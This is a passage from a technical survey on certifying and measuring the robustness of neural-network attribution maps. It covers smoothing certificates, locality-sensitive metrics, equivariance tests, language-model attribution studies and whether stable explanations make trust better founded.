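Their remedy, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gives a score of 1 to the top fraction $\tau$ of features in each noisy copy and 0 to the rest. A feature's average is the share of copies in which it ranked in that top fraction. A variant that kept intermediate values was nearly as useless as plain SmoothGrad until the researchers capped the top 1% of scores at 1. This supports the explanation about scale.

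### A certificate worked through

A program can't average over infinitely many noisy copies, so the certificate also has to allow for sampling error. With $q$ copies and $n$ features, every estimated score is within

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

of its true value with probability at least $p$. Levine and colleagues used $n = 150{,}528$, $p = 0.95$ and $q = 8{,}192$, which gives $c = 0.031$.

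With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ again, a feature that reached the top group in 90% of the copies has an estimated score of 0.9. Subtracting the sampling error leaves 0.869. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.122, subtracting $2\rho/\sigma = 0.3$ leaves 0.822, and applying $\Phi$ gives 0.795. Subtracting the sampling error again, to allow for error in a rival feature's score, leaves 0.764. The feature is therefore sure to stay ahead of any rival whose estimated score is 0.764 or less. If it ranks seventh and the thirteenth feature scores 0.75, the certificate guarantees that at least 70% of the top ten features stay in the top ten.

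| Noisy copies | Sampling error | Highest rival score that 0.90 is sure to beat |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | none |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.84 |

Fifty copies are enough for a good-looking SmoothGrad map but can't certify anything here.

Another of their theorems starts from a feature's median rank. Each noisy copy assigns a one to $\tau n$ features, so only a limited number of features can have a high average. With the settings above and $\tau = 0.1$, a feature that ranks in the top 10% in at least half the copies is guaranteed to stay in the top 31% of the averaged map.

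Levine and colleagues computed certificates for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet images, with $k$ set to a fifth of the features and $\rho = 0.03$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This perturbation is so small that changing 58 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255 uses it up. Changing every value by eight levels, as many attacks are allowed to, moves the image about 400 times as far as $\rho$ allows.

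A map with a weak certificate isn't necessarily fragile. Under attack on CIFAR-10, the squared-gradient version of SmoothGrad was about as stable as the sparsified map, even though it had almost no certificate on ImageNet. An MNIST network trained with a penalty on changes in its saliency map kept more than 80% of the map's top features under attack, compared with 57% for an ordinary network, but this training came with no guarantee.

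### Averaging over a ball

Wang and Kong aim for a limit on cosine similarity instead of rank. Their smoothed map $h(x)$ is the average of the original maps $g$ at points spread evenly through a ball of radius $r$ around the image. If an attacker moves the image by $\epsilon$, the ball moves too. Points in the overlap contribute the same amount to both averages, so only points inside exactly one of the balls can make a difference. If no map in either ball is longer than $M$, then

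$$\|h(\tilde x) - h(x)\| \;\le\; a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. This limit on the distance is correct.

The next step isn't. Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine similarity is at least $\|h\|/\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + a^2}$, because they take the worst change to be at right angles to the original map. A change that also points partly backwards turns the map further. If the map has length 5 and the change has length 3, their formula gives 0.86, but the cosine can fall to 0.80. The correct limit is

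$$\cos\big(h(x), h(\tilde x)\big) \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h(x)\|^2} \qquad \text{if } a < \|h(x)\|$$

and if $a$ is larger than $\|h(x)\|$ there is no limit at all. Suppose that two balls barely overlap, and that the map is $u$ throughout one and $-u$ throughout the other. The averages then point in almost opposite directions, while the published formula promises a cosine of about 0.45.

Wang and Kong's main results are lower bounds of 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet, for perturbations of length 0.5 to 2 and balls of radius 0.5 to 3.5. Their formula gives a value below 0.71 only when $a$ is larger than $\|h\|$, so because of the mistake, none of these bounds is guaranteed to hold.

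They attacked 200,000 images for each MNIST setting without violating the bound, even though it doesn't hold in general. This illustrates the difference between empirical and certified robustness. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, had earlier supported a different bound with more than 10 million attacks. That bound assumes that the network is locally linear, and no number of attacks can establish that it holds where the assumption fails.

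The corrected certificate works only for much smaller perturbations. An average can't be longer than the longest map in it, so $a < \|h\|$ requires the balls to share more than half their volume. Two intervals of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart share 93% of their length, but two balls with the same radius and separation in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image share only about 4.5% of their volume. For balls of this radius to share more than half, their centres must be less than 0.17 apart on MNIST and 0.012 apart on ImageNet. The published table allows a perturbation of 0.40 on MNIST at this radius for a cosine of 0.9.

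Estimating the average took 100,000 samples per image, or about 15 seconds for an ImageNet picture. Smoothing is a reasonable but unreliable defence. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Kendall correlation of attacked IG maps from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary network, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 for a network trained with IG-NORM.

### Certifying one pixel at a time

A single overlap score doesn't identify the pixels that a user can rely on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They compute the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and label each pixel "important" if it falls in the top $K$ per cent and "unimportant" if not. A pixel keeps its label if a statistical test shows that the label holds in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies (this $\tau$ is unrelated to Levine's). Otherwise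 the pixel turns grey, meaning no guarantee. The certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. By Levine's limit on averages, a perturbation of that length can lower a share of 75% to 50% at worst, so the label still holds for the majority of copies. Rerunning the procedure on the altered image might turn the pixel grey, but should almost never give it the opposite label.

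A much stricter threshold would need more than a hundred copies. Even if a pixel has the same label in all 100, the test can show only that the true share is above about 93%, so no method had any certified pixels at $\tau = 0.95$.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images, using four convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. For maps computed at the input-pixel level, RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records how the output changes, had the most certified pixels. LRP came next among the methods they could run on the convolutional networks. Plain gradients, gradient × input and IG had almost none. Many of the training methods above try to stabilise IG, but the comparison didn't include networks trained for stable attributions.

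RISE is expensive to certify. It used 6,000 masks per map, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs of the network for one image.

### What the certificate covers, and what smoothing costs

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed map. The original saliency or IG map can still change completely under the same perturbation, so if a developer certifies the smoothed map but displays the original, the guarantees don't cover what users see.

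More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a less specific explanation. Wang and Kong note that if the radius of the ball grows without limit, the averages at any two images become identical. Even with moderate noise, the map describes a different function from the one that makes the prediction, as it does with β-smoothing.

Sparsifying removes more detail, because a feature that ranks first in every noisy copy gets the same score of 1 as a feature that only just makes the top 10% in every copy. The guarantees also cover perturbations that change the predicted label, although a faithful map arguably should change in those cases.

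Smoothing doesn't always make the maps worse at locating objects. Wang and Kong used a test that puts pictures of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the right picture. The share was 0.40 for IG and 0.41 for its smoothed version. Anani and colleagues used a similar test and found that stable maps can still fail to locate the right picture. In the final layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients had the most certified pixels but located the right picture no better than chance, because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image.

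### Certifying the network's own gradient

Wicker and colleagues bound the saliency map without smoothing. They replace each input value with an interval and calculate an interval for each later value, first forward through the network and then backward through the gradient calculation. Suppose a ReLU unit receives $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.9 and 1.1. Its input lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the unit may be on or off, and its gradient with respect to $x_1$ lies between 0 and 2. The final intervals contain every saliency map that the attacker can produce.

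The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes, but the intervals are wider than necessary because they include combinations of values that no single image produces. Ordinary networks therefore rarely get a useful certificate. Wicker and colleagues add the width of the intervals to the training loss. This was the only method they tested that produced certifiable networks on all six datasets, which ranged from financial tables to colour medical images.

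Here the guarantee covers the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions, so the method constrains the network instead of altering the map. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, training for very wide input ranges produced a linear classifier. Its gradient is the same for every input, but a straight line can't follow the curved boundary between the classes.

### Guarantees for other explanations and threats

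For networks that classify graphs, the explanation is a set of important edges. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) guarantees, on one synthetic dataset, that at least two of the five relevant edges stay in the explanation when an attacker changes 6.2 edges on average. A circuit is the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses randomised smoothing to choose a circuit's components and certifies that choice against small edits to the dataset used to find the circuit. Wang and Jia's *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) addresses an attacker who alters words to change the prediction and tries to keep those words out of the explanation. It guarantees that the top-ranked words include some of the altered ones.

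Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify the prediction rather than the attribution map. They show a classifier only the patches that an explanation selects, then add others and check whether the prediction holds. In one example, the classifier predicts "loggerhead sea turtle" from the selected patches, but "coral reef" when three more are added. An earlier certificate smooths the classifier by randomly hiding patches. Even when it hides three quarters of them, which greatly reduces accuracy, it can guarantee the prediction against at most two added patches out of 196.

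Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often the prediction stays the same under random additions. About 150 samples are enough to get within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 90% confidence, and the classifier needs no smoothing. But the guarantee covers only the average case, and an attacker would not choose the patches at random.

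## What the measures of robustness reward

A guarantee that 30% of the top features stay in place is useful only if losing the others would really change the explanation, and often it wouldn't. Most of the scores above are top-k intersections or rank correlations, which compare two maps pixel by pixel and ignore how far a highlight has moved.

### When a highlight moves by one pixel

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023) that top-k intersection makes attributions look more fragile than they are, because it counts even a one-pixel shift as a complete miss. They argue that it also makes random noise look like a strong attack for the same reason.

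Their alternative, LENS (from "locality-sensitive"), gives credit for near misses. Let $S$ be the $k$ highest-scored pixels before the perturbation, $T$ the $k$ highest afterwards, and $N_w(S)$ all the pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. LENS gives two scores:

$$\text{old near new} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{new near old} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

With $w = 0$, both equal the top-k intersection. Suppose a 5 × 5 pixel map has its three highest scores in row 2, columns 1 to 3, and $w = 1$.

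| Top three afterwards (row, column) | Top-3 intersection | Old near new | New near old |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1), (3,2), (3,3) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| (3,2), (5,4), (5,5) | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| (5,3), (5,4), (5,5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row shows why both scores are needed. One new pixel beside the old highlight is enough for a perfect "old near new" score, even though the rest of the highlight has moved to the far corner.

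Kamath and colleagues also adapt rank correlation, first replacing each pixel's score with the average over its window. This averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so Wang, Wang and colleagues' Hessian bound on changes in the gradient still holds.

Here are their results for the IG maps of ordinary networks. The ImageNet network is SqueezeNet, which Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked.

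| Images | Perturbation | Window | Top-k intersection | Old near new | New near old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-k attack | 3 × 3 | 46% | 94% | 62% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-k attack | 3 × 3 | 38% | 94% | 91% |
| Flower | Top-k attack | 5 × 5 | 18% | 51% | 41% |
| ImageNet | Top-k attack | 7 × 7 | 5% | 32% | 28% |
| ImageNet | Random noise | 7 × 7 | 31% | 85% | 85% |

Most of the damage from random noise disappears when the measure allows for small shifts. Only 31% of the top pixels stay in place, close to the figure of under 30% that Ghorbani and colleagues found, but 85% have a counterpart within three pixels. The top-k attack on ImageNet is still strong, because it moves about 70% of the highlight more than three pixels. The choice of measure therefore largely explains the alarming result for noise, but not the result for deliberate attacks.

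Even the LENS scores may overstate robustness. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image, 3 × 3 windows around 100 scattered pixels can cover the whole image. Kamath and colleagues also built an attack aimed directly at LENS, but it did less damage than the original top-k attack, even as measured by LENS. The LENS attack therefore didn't find the worst case, and a better one might lower the scores in the table.

They also showed people a flower photograph with two maps, one from before a perturbation and one from after, and reported that 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection. This is weak support for LENS, because a response counted for top-k only if the participant preferred the original map. Someone who found the maps dissimilar but thought both related to the image was counted in favour of LENS.

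### Spreading out the top pixels

The highest-scored pixels often sit in one small cluster, which an attacker can displace all at once. Kamath and colleagues therefore propose selecting a more diverse set of pixels. Their method picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes the others in the window around it, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has $k$.

They state that this procedure finds the highest total score of any set spaced this way, but that isn't always true. If five pixels in a row score 2, 3, 2, 0 and 0, with $k = 2$ and $w = 1$, the procedure picks the pixel that scores 3 and then one that scores 0, for a total of 3. The two pixels that score 2 are also far enough apart, and their total is 4.

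The larger problem is that well-spaced windows cover most of the image. On ImageNet, 1,000 windows of 7 × 7 pixels placed at random would cover about 61% of a 227 × 227 image, and spacing them out would cover more. Two unrelated maps could therefore get a "new near old" score above 60%. After the top-k attack, the diverse version of this score was 73%, compared with 28% without the spacing. Much of that difference probably comes from coverage rather than a steadier explanation.

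### Does adversarial training still help on larger datasets?

The new measures also change how much training appears to help. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raises the top-k intersection of attacked IG maps from 38% to 74%, but raises "old near new" only from 94% to 97%. Either ordinary training was already nearly good enough, or the windows are too large to show the difference. On Flower, the new measure still shows a large gain, with "old near new" rising from 51% to 92%.

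Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. Their evidence comes from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random noise. (Gradient SHAP averages gradients taken between the input and random baselines.)

| Map | Top-k, ordinary | Top-k, adversarial | New near old, ordinary | New near old, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
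| Input × gradient | 33% | 17% | 78% | 73% |
| IG | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |
| Gradient SHAP | 23% | 17% | 65% | 73% |
| LRP | 10% | 24% | 25% | 41% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

Adversarial training makes four of the six kinds of map less stable when measured by top-k intersection, but four of the six more stable when measured by LENS. The conclusion therefore depends largely on the measure that the same paper criticises.

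The comparison between small and large datasets also mixes two kinds of test, because the clearest gains on small datasets were measured under attack and the ImageNet figures under noise. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the top-k intersection of IG maps under attack from 46% to 54% but lowered it under noise from 74% to 69%, so worse results under noise don't rule out better resistance to attack. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to ImageNet pictures, they found far higher rank correlations for adversarially trained networks, including a ResNet-50. We can't assume that the gains on small datasets carry over to ImageNet, but these results don't show that they vanish.

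### Blaming the method or the network

Kiourti and colleagues want to score attribution methods independently of how well the network was trained, so they object that an attack exploits the network's own weaknesses.

With $S_y$ for the logit of the predicted class, their test counts an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ if

$$|S_y(x) - S_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

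Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance $\|A(x) - A(\tilde x)\|_2$ between the attribution maps of similar inputs of the same class. A lower OSR means more robust attributions.

Random noise is a poor source of similar inputs. In one example, changing each pixel by up to 0.05 made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Kiourti and colleagues instead train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. Its generator produces images, and its discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, which here are about 1,500 copies of the single image $x$. Extra loss terms keep the predicted class unchanged and control the logit. Training each GAN takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

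As printed, the logit term reverses the definition. It is $\delta$ minus the fall in the logit if the fall is less than $\delta$, and zero otherwise, so with $\delta = 5$ an image whose logit hasn't changed gets a penalty of 5, while one whose logit has fallen by 8 gets none. Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stay within the limit anyway. But a limit of 5 is loose, since in the earlier example of a "dog" logit that falls from 12 while "cat" stays at 5, a fall to 7 would still count as similar.

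They trained an accurate network and an inaccurate one on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a chest X-ray dataset, giving the inaccurate networks only one or two passes through the data. A conventional sensitivity score, based on nearby training images, ranked IG last on the accurate CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the inaccurate one. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset. SmoothGrad came second for robustness and last for faithfulness, while IG and input × gradient were less robust but more faithful.

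A constant ranking doesn't prove that OSR measures the right thing, even though it was the intended result. The formula doesn't rescale the maps, so some of the consistency may reflect how large each method's values tend to be.

The ranking also cannot be independent of the network in general. One example has the inputs (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.05), two networks that each give both inputs the same output, and an IG baseline of zero.

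| Network | Change in gradient map | Change in IG map |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 0.14 |
| $\mathrm{softplus}_{100}(x_1) + \mathrm{softplus}_{100}(x_2)$ | 1.4 | 0.07 |

The gradient is the steadier method on the linear network and IG on the curved one.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to separate the two influences mathematically. Their method, ERIG, follows the path used by IG, but divides each step's change in output among the pixels according to weights that add up to one:

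$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. When the input moves, the map changes partly because the output along the path changes, which is the network's share, and partly because the weights change, which is the method's share. Their bound on the method's share shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$.

A very high $\tau$ therefore eliminates the method's share, but only by giving every pixel the same weight, so the map no longer shows which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues chose $\tau = 3$, where ERIG matched the best rival methods on faithfulness tests that rank pixels.

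Their results also show that a map can seem much more robust because its values are small. On a ResNet-101, the max-sensitivity of ERIG was about 8,000 times lower than that of IG. ERIG spreads the output over some 150,000 pixel values, so its scores and the changes in them are tiny. With a measure that divides by the size of the map and of the perturbation, ERIG's advantage was 28-fold, and only 4-fold on the transformer ViT-Base.

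The practical reply to Kiourti and colleagues is that a user sees the map but not what caused it. The doctor in the pathology example would take tissue from the wrong place whether the network or the attribution method had moved the highlight. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a finished system therefore needs to test the network and the method together, under the perturbations it expects.

### Transformations with a known answer

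With noise and attacks, nobody knows how much the map ought to change. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, avoid this problem by using networks whose output provably stays the same under some transformation. For example, certain networks give the same diagnosis if a heartbeat recording starts slightly later and the missing part wraps around to the end. The attribution map should then shift by the same amount. This property is called equivariance, and their score for it is

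$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \cos\big(A(gx),\; gA(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of transformations. Suppose that a recording has four values and the map is (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0). After a shift of one place it should be (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1). A map that stayed put would look perfectly stable by the usual measures, but its cosine with the correct answer is only 0.11.

Gradients pass this test if the transformation only rearranges the input values. If $f(Px) = f(x)$ for a rearrangement $P$, differentiating both sides gives $\nabla f(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x)$. IG also passes if the transformation leaves its baseline unchanged, as it does when the baseline is an all-black image. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that Gradient SHAP and feature permutation failed because they use random baselines. In one case, shifting a picture of a T-shirt left the class probability exactly the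 same but changed the Gradient SHAP map.

The test and top-k intersection can give opposite results. In the earlier two-unit network, the attack swapped the two feature values. Because the network treats both features alike, the correct map swaps its scores too. The gradient does this, so its equivariance score is 1. The top-1 intersection is zero, even for the smoother network, whose two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

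Many real networks are only approximately symmetric, and the result for gradients does not hold for them. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained image networks whose predictions stayed almost unchanged when they rotated or reflected the picture, yet the gradients lost much of their equivariance during training. Two outputs can be nearly equal while their gradients differ greatly, just as a small ripple in the loss can have a steep slope. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains for consistency under geometric transformations and evaluates this approach on ImageNet and ten related benchmarks.

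### The same input, a retrained network

An explanation can also change when the input stays the same but the model is retrained. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a random sample of the training data, train a new model on it, and compute SHAP values. With 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, three such models all classified leukaemia perfectly, but their three most important genes differed. They also trained a vision transformer 50 times and examined an image of a ship that most versions recognised. The most important patch was on the water for one version and on the ship for another.

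Their score for a feature combines its results from all the runs:

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

$P_0$ is the share of runs in which the feature gets no credit, $m$ is its median total credit in the other runs, and $s$ is the standard deviation over all runs. A gene with $m = 10$, $s = 2$ and $P_0 = 0$ scores 50. A gene with the same median but $s = 8$ and $P_0 = 0.4$ scores 7.5.

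In a simulation with 1,000 features, 10 of them useful, a single SHAP run ranked five of the useful features in its top 12 and assigned no importance to the strongest one. RoSHAP ranked eight of them in its top 12, whether it used 10 runs or 1,000.

Averaging attributions over many models works well for a biologist choosing which genes to study, because the question is about the disease rather than any one model. It is less suitable for explaining a single deployed network. If that network recognises ships by the water, a map averaged over 50 networks would hide this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two genes always have the same value, one model may use the first and an equally accurate model the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must then either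 be wrong about one of them or leave the two genes tied, which makes it incomplete.

### Large vision and language models

Recent evidence on large image classifiers is mostly about attribution methods rather than training. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers, and that one common faithfulness measure barely distinguished the methods. The training comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* includes a transformer, but its main results use only ten ImageNet classes.

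There is little evidence on language models. The largest recent study, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 64,800 cases from three datasets. The researchers removed each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's confidence, then edited the text and checked whether the same word still had the most effect.

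| Model | Top word changed | Top word changed, same label |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The larger generative models look much steadier, even when the label stays the same. But most of the instability came from destructive edits. Deleting random words changed BERT's and RoBERTa's top word 83% of the time on average, while replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into German and back changed it only about 3% of the time. The edits were random, whereas Ivankay and colleagues searched for the synonyms that changed the attributions most.

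Very confident models may also get better scores than they deserve. If a model's confidence stays the same whichever word is removed, every word has an importance score of zero. Zhang and colleagues break such ties by taking the leftmost word, which will often be the same before and after the edit. Comparing only cases where the label is unchanged doesn't remove this effect, and larger models may well be confident more often.

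Other studies are smaller. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of essential tokens before and after. The average intersection over union was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all now old models. *The Attribution Impossibility* ranked the words in ten sentences by attention weights. After small random changes to the model's weights, 88% of neighbouring pairs of tokens swapped order in more than a tenth of the altered models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was 14.5%. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

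IG, which many of the training methods above try to stabilise, may be a poor choice for language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that the path from an all-zero baseline passes through inputs unlike any real text. In its example, IG gives too much credit to early words and obscures the decisive one, "Columbia". *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its curvature-based attributions change less than those of rival methods when noise is added to the word representations of Microsoft's Phi-3. None of these studies trains a language model to have stable attributions.

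It isn't clear that the ranking of words should stay the same. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* gives up some rank correlation between paraphrases to avoid crediting redundant parts of a prompt. If a prompt states a fact twice, the model may need neither statement on its own. Deleting one makes the other essential, so a faithful attribution map has to change even though the answer stays the same.

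## Whether robust or aligned explanations make trust better founded

Developers usually want stable or aligned explanations so that people can trust a network for good reasons. The argument is that a stable attribution map is more likely to be faithful, that a faithful map helps people, and that people helped in this way will trust the network when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Each step can fail, and the last two depend on how people behave, which robustness scores can't measure.

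### Feeling trust and having good grounds for it

Trust is a willingness to rely on a prediction, and it is well founded if the user relies on correct predictions more readily than on wrong ones. Suppose that a network makes 100 predictions, 80 of them correct, and that a user accepts 80% of them whether or not they are correct. The user accepts 64 correct predictions and rejects 4 wrong ones, which makes 68 good decisions. If an explanation persuades the user to accept 95% of predictions, again whether or not they are correct, the number of good decisions rises to 77, but the user catches only one of the 20 mistakes. Explanations can therefore improve users' accuracy merely by making them less critical of a network that is usually right.

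Bhusal and colleagues ran what seems to be the only experiment that compares people's reactions to maps from ordinary and robustly trained networks. They showed gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Without knowing which network had produced each map, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on whether it was sufficient to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

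| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the most accurate networks. The robust networks they preferred make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. More trust might still be reasonable where attacks are likely, since adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 9.5% to 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST. But the students were judging maps, not attack results. Some explained their preference by saying the map matched the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

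The students also didn't have to decide whether individual predictions were correct. The experiment therefore shows that robust training can increase the trust people feel, but not whether that trust is better founded. No published experiment seems to have tested this for robustly trained networks.

### From stable to faithful

Chen and colleagues, who developed IG-NORM, hold that a model with brittle attributions can never be trusted, but that robust attributions may still be wrong.

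A network's predictions can deserve trust even when its explanations are fragile. A clinic that has checked a network against 10,000 biopsies, for example, has good grounds to trust its predictions on similar patients. But the clinic can't cite an attribution map as a reason to believe a particular prediction if an indistinguishable scan would have given a different map. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that users may expect each prediction to have a single explanation, so unstable explanations cast doubt on all of them. It also warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for data other than images.

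The second half is right, because the earlier program that prints the same false map for every input is stable without being faithful. But a single network can still have maps that are both stable and faithful. The limit proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* does not rule this out, since it concerns rankings that have to hold across different models.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that robust attribution might remove spurious correlations, because a network's output shouldn't be reliably attributable to them. This seems doubtful for many shortcuts. A hospital tag, for example, is large and sharp, so a change of a few brightness levels doesn't hide it. A network could rely on the tag, and its attributions could still highlight the tag under every attack.

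It is hard to measure whether robust training makes attribution maps more faithful, because a network's confidence affects the scores. A common test, Deletion, removes the highest-scored pixels step by step and averages the probability of the predicted class along the way, with lower scores counting as better. Nourelahi and colleagues found that this favours robust networks because they are less confident even before any pixels are removed. On images that both classified correctly, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and a robust one 0.56. If deleting pixels cut both probabilities by the same proportion at every step, the robust network's score would be 37% lower even though its map was no more faithful. Insertion, the reverse test, favours ordinary networks because they are more confident.

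Developers can also deliberately make models display misleading explanations, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* notes.

### What an attribution can't establish

Even a correctly computed map may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might ask whether a tag affects a diagnosis.

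Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output. It is linear if each feature gets the score it would get alone when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The difficulty already arises with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Network's output | IG score at 1 | Effect of raising the feature slightly |
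|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1.5 at ½, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at ½, then stays flat | 1 | No change |

Because of completeness, all three networks get the same score, so an applicant who saw a positive score for income couldn't tell whether to earn more. The theorem extends this to rich classes of models with many features. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input, some pair of models behaves in those two ways and gets the same attribution. A test based only on the attributions therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing. Its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which is the total for a coin flip.

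Stabilising the IG map doesn't solve this. All three networks in the table are exactly linear near the input of 1, so small perturbations hardly change their scores. The networks differ between the baseline and the input, and training on small neighbourhoods of real images doesn't directly constrain how they behave there.

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and IG came close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the feature mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did so on images. The image test is rather harsh because it evaluates individual pixels, while a user would more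 likely ask about a region.

The plain gradient does answer questions about sufficiently small changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove, and this gives the best theoretical reason to want a smooth network. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top\delta\big| \le \tfrac12 L\,\|\delta\|^2$$

For the earlier network of two softplus units, changing one feature by 0.1 gives a maximum error of 0.125 with $\beta = 100$ and 0.00125 with $\beta = 1$. A smooth network's gradient map therefore stays accurate for larger changes. The network itself must be smooth for this benefit to hold, and the benefit doesn't extend to IG with a distant baseline.

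For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the output. A hospital could paste the tag onto 100 scans and count how many diagnoses change. But someone has to suspect the tag first, and one of the main reasons to look at a map is to find features no one suspected.

### When the map was a training target

An attribution map is evidence of how a network works only if the map would have looked different had the network worked differently. Training the network to improve its map weakens this evidence, because the training rewards a good-looking map even if the network still uses a shortcut.

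Suppose a developer thinks a network is equally likely to rely on the lungs or on a hospital tag. Among ordinary networks, the map highlights the lungs in 80% of those that use the lungs and 10% of those that use the tag. A map that highlights the lungs then raises the odds that the network uses them from 1:1 to 8:1. After alignment training, the figures might be 95% and 60%, because some networks have learned to produce the expected map while still using the tag. The same map now multiplies the odds by only 1.6. If training has also made lung-based networks three times as common as tag-based ones, the final odds are about 5:1. The network is more likely to use the lungs than it was before training, but a developer who sees the map has less reason to be confident of this than with an ordinary network.

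These figures are invented, but a real network can satisfy the loss in the same ways. A penalised gradient can be zero at every training image while the tag still determines the diagnosis, and a shift in the logits can make a map resemble the image without changing any prediction.

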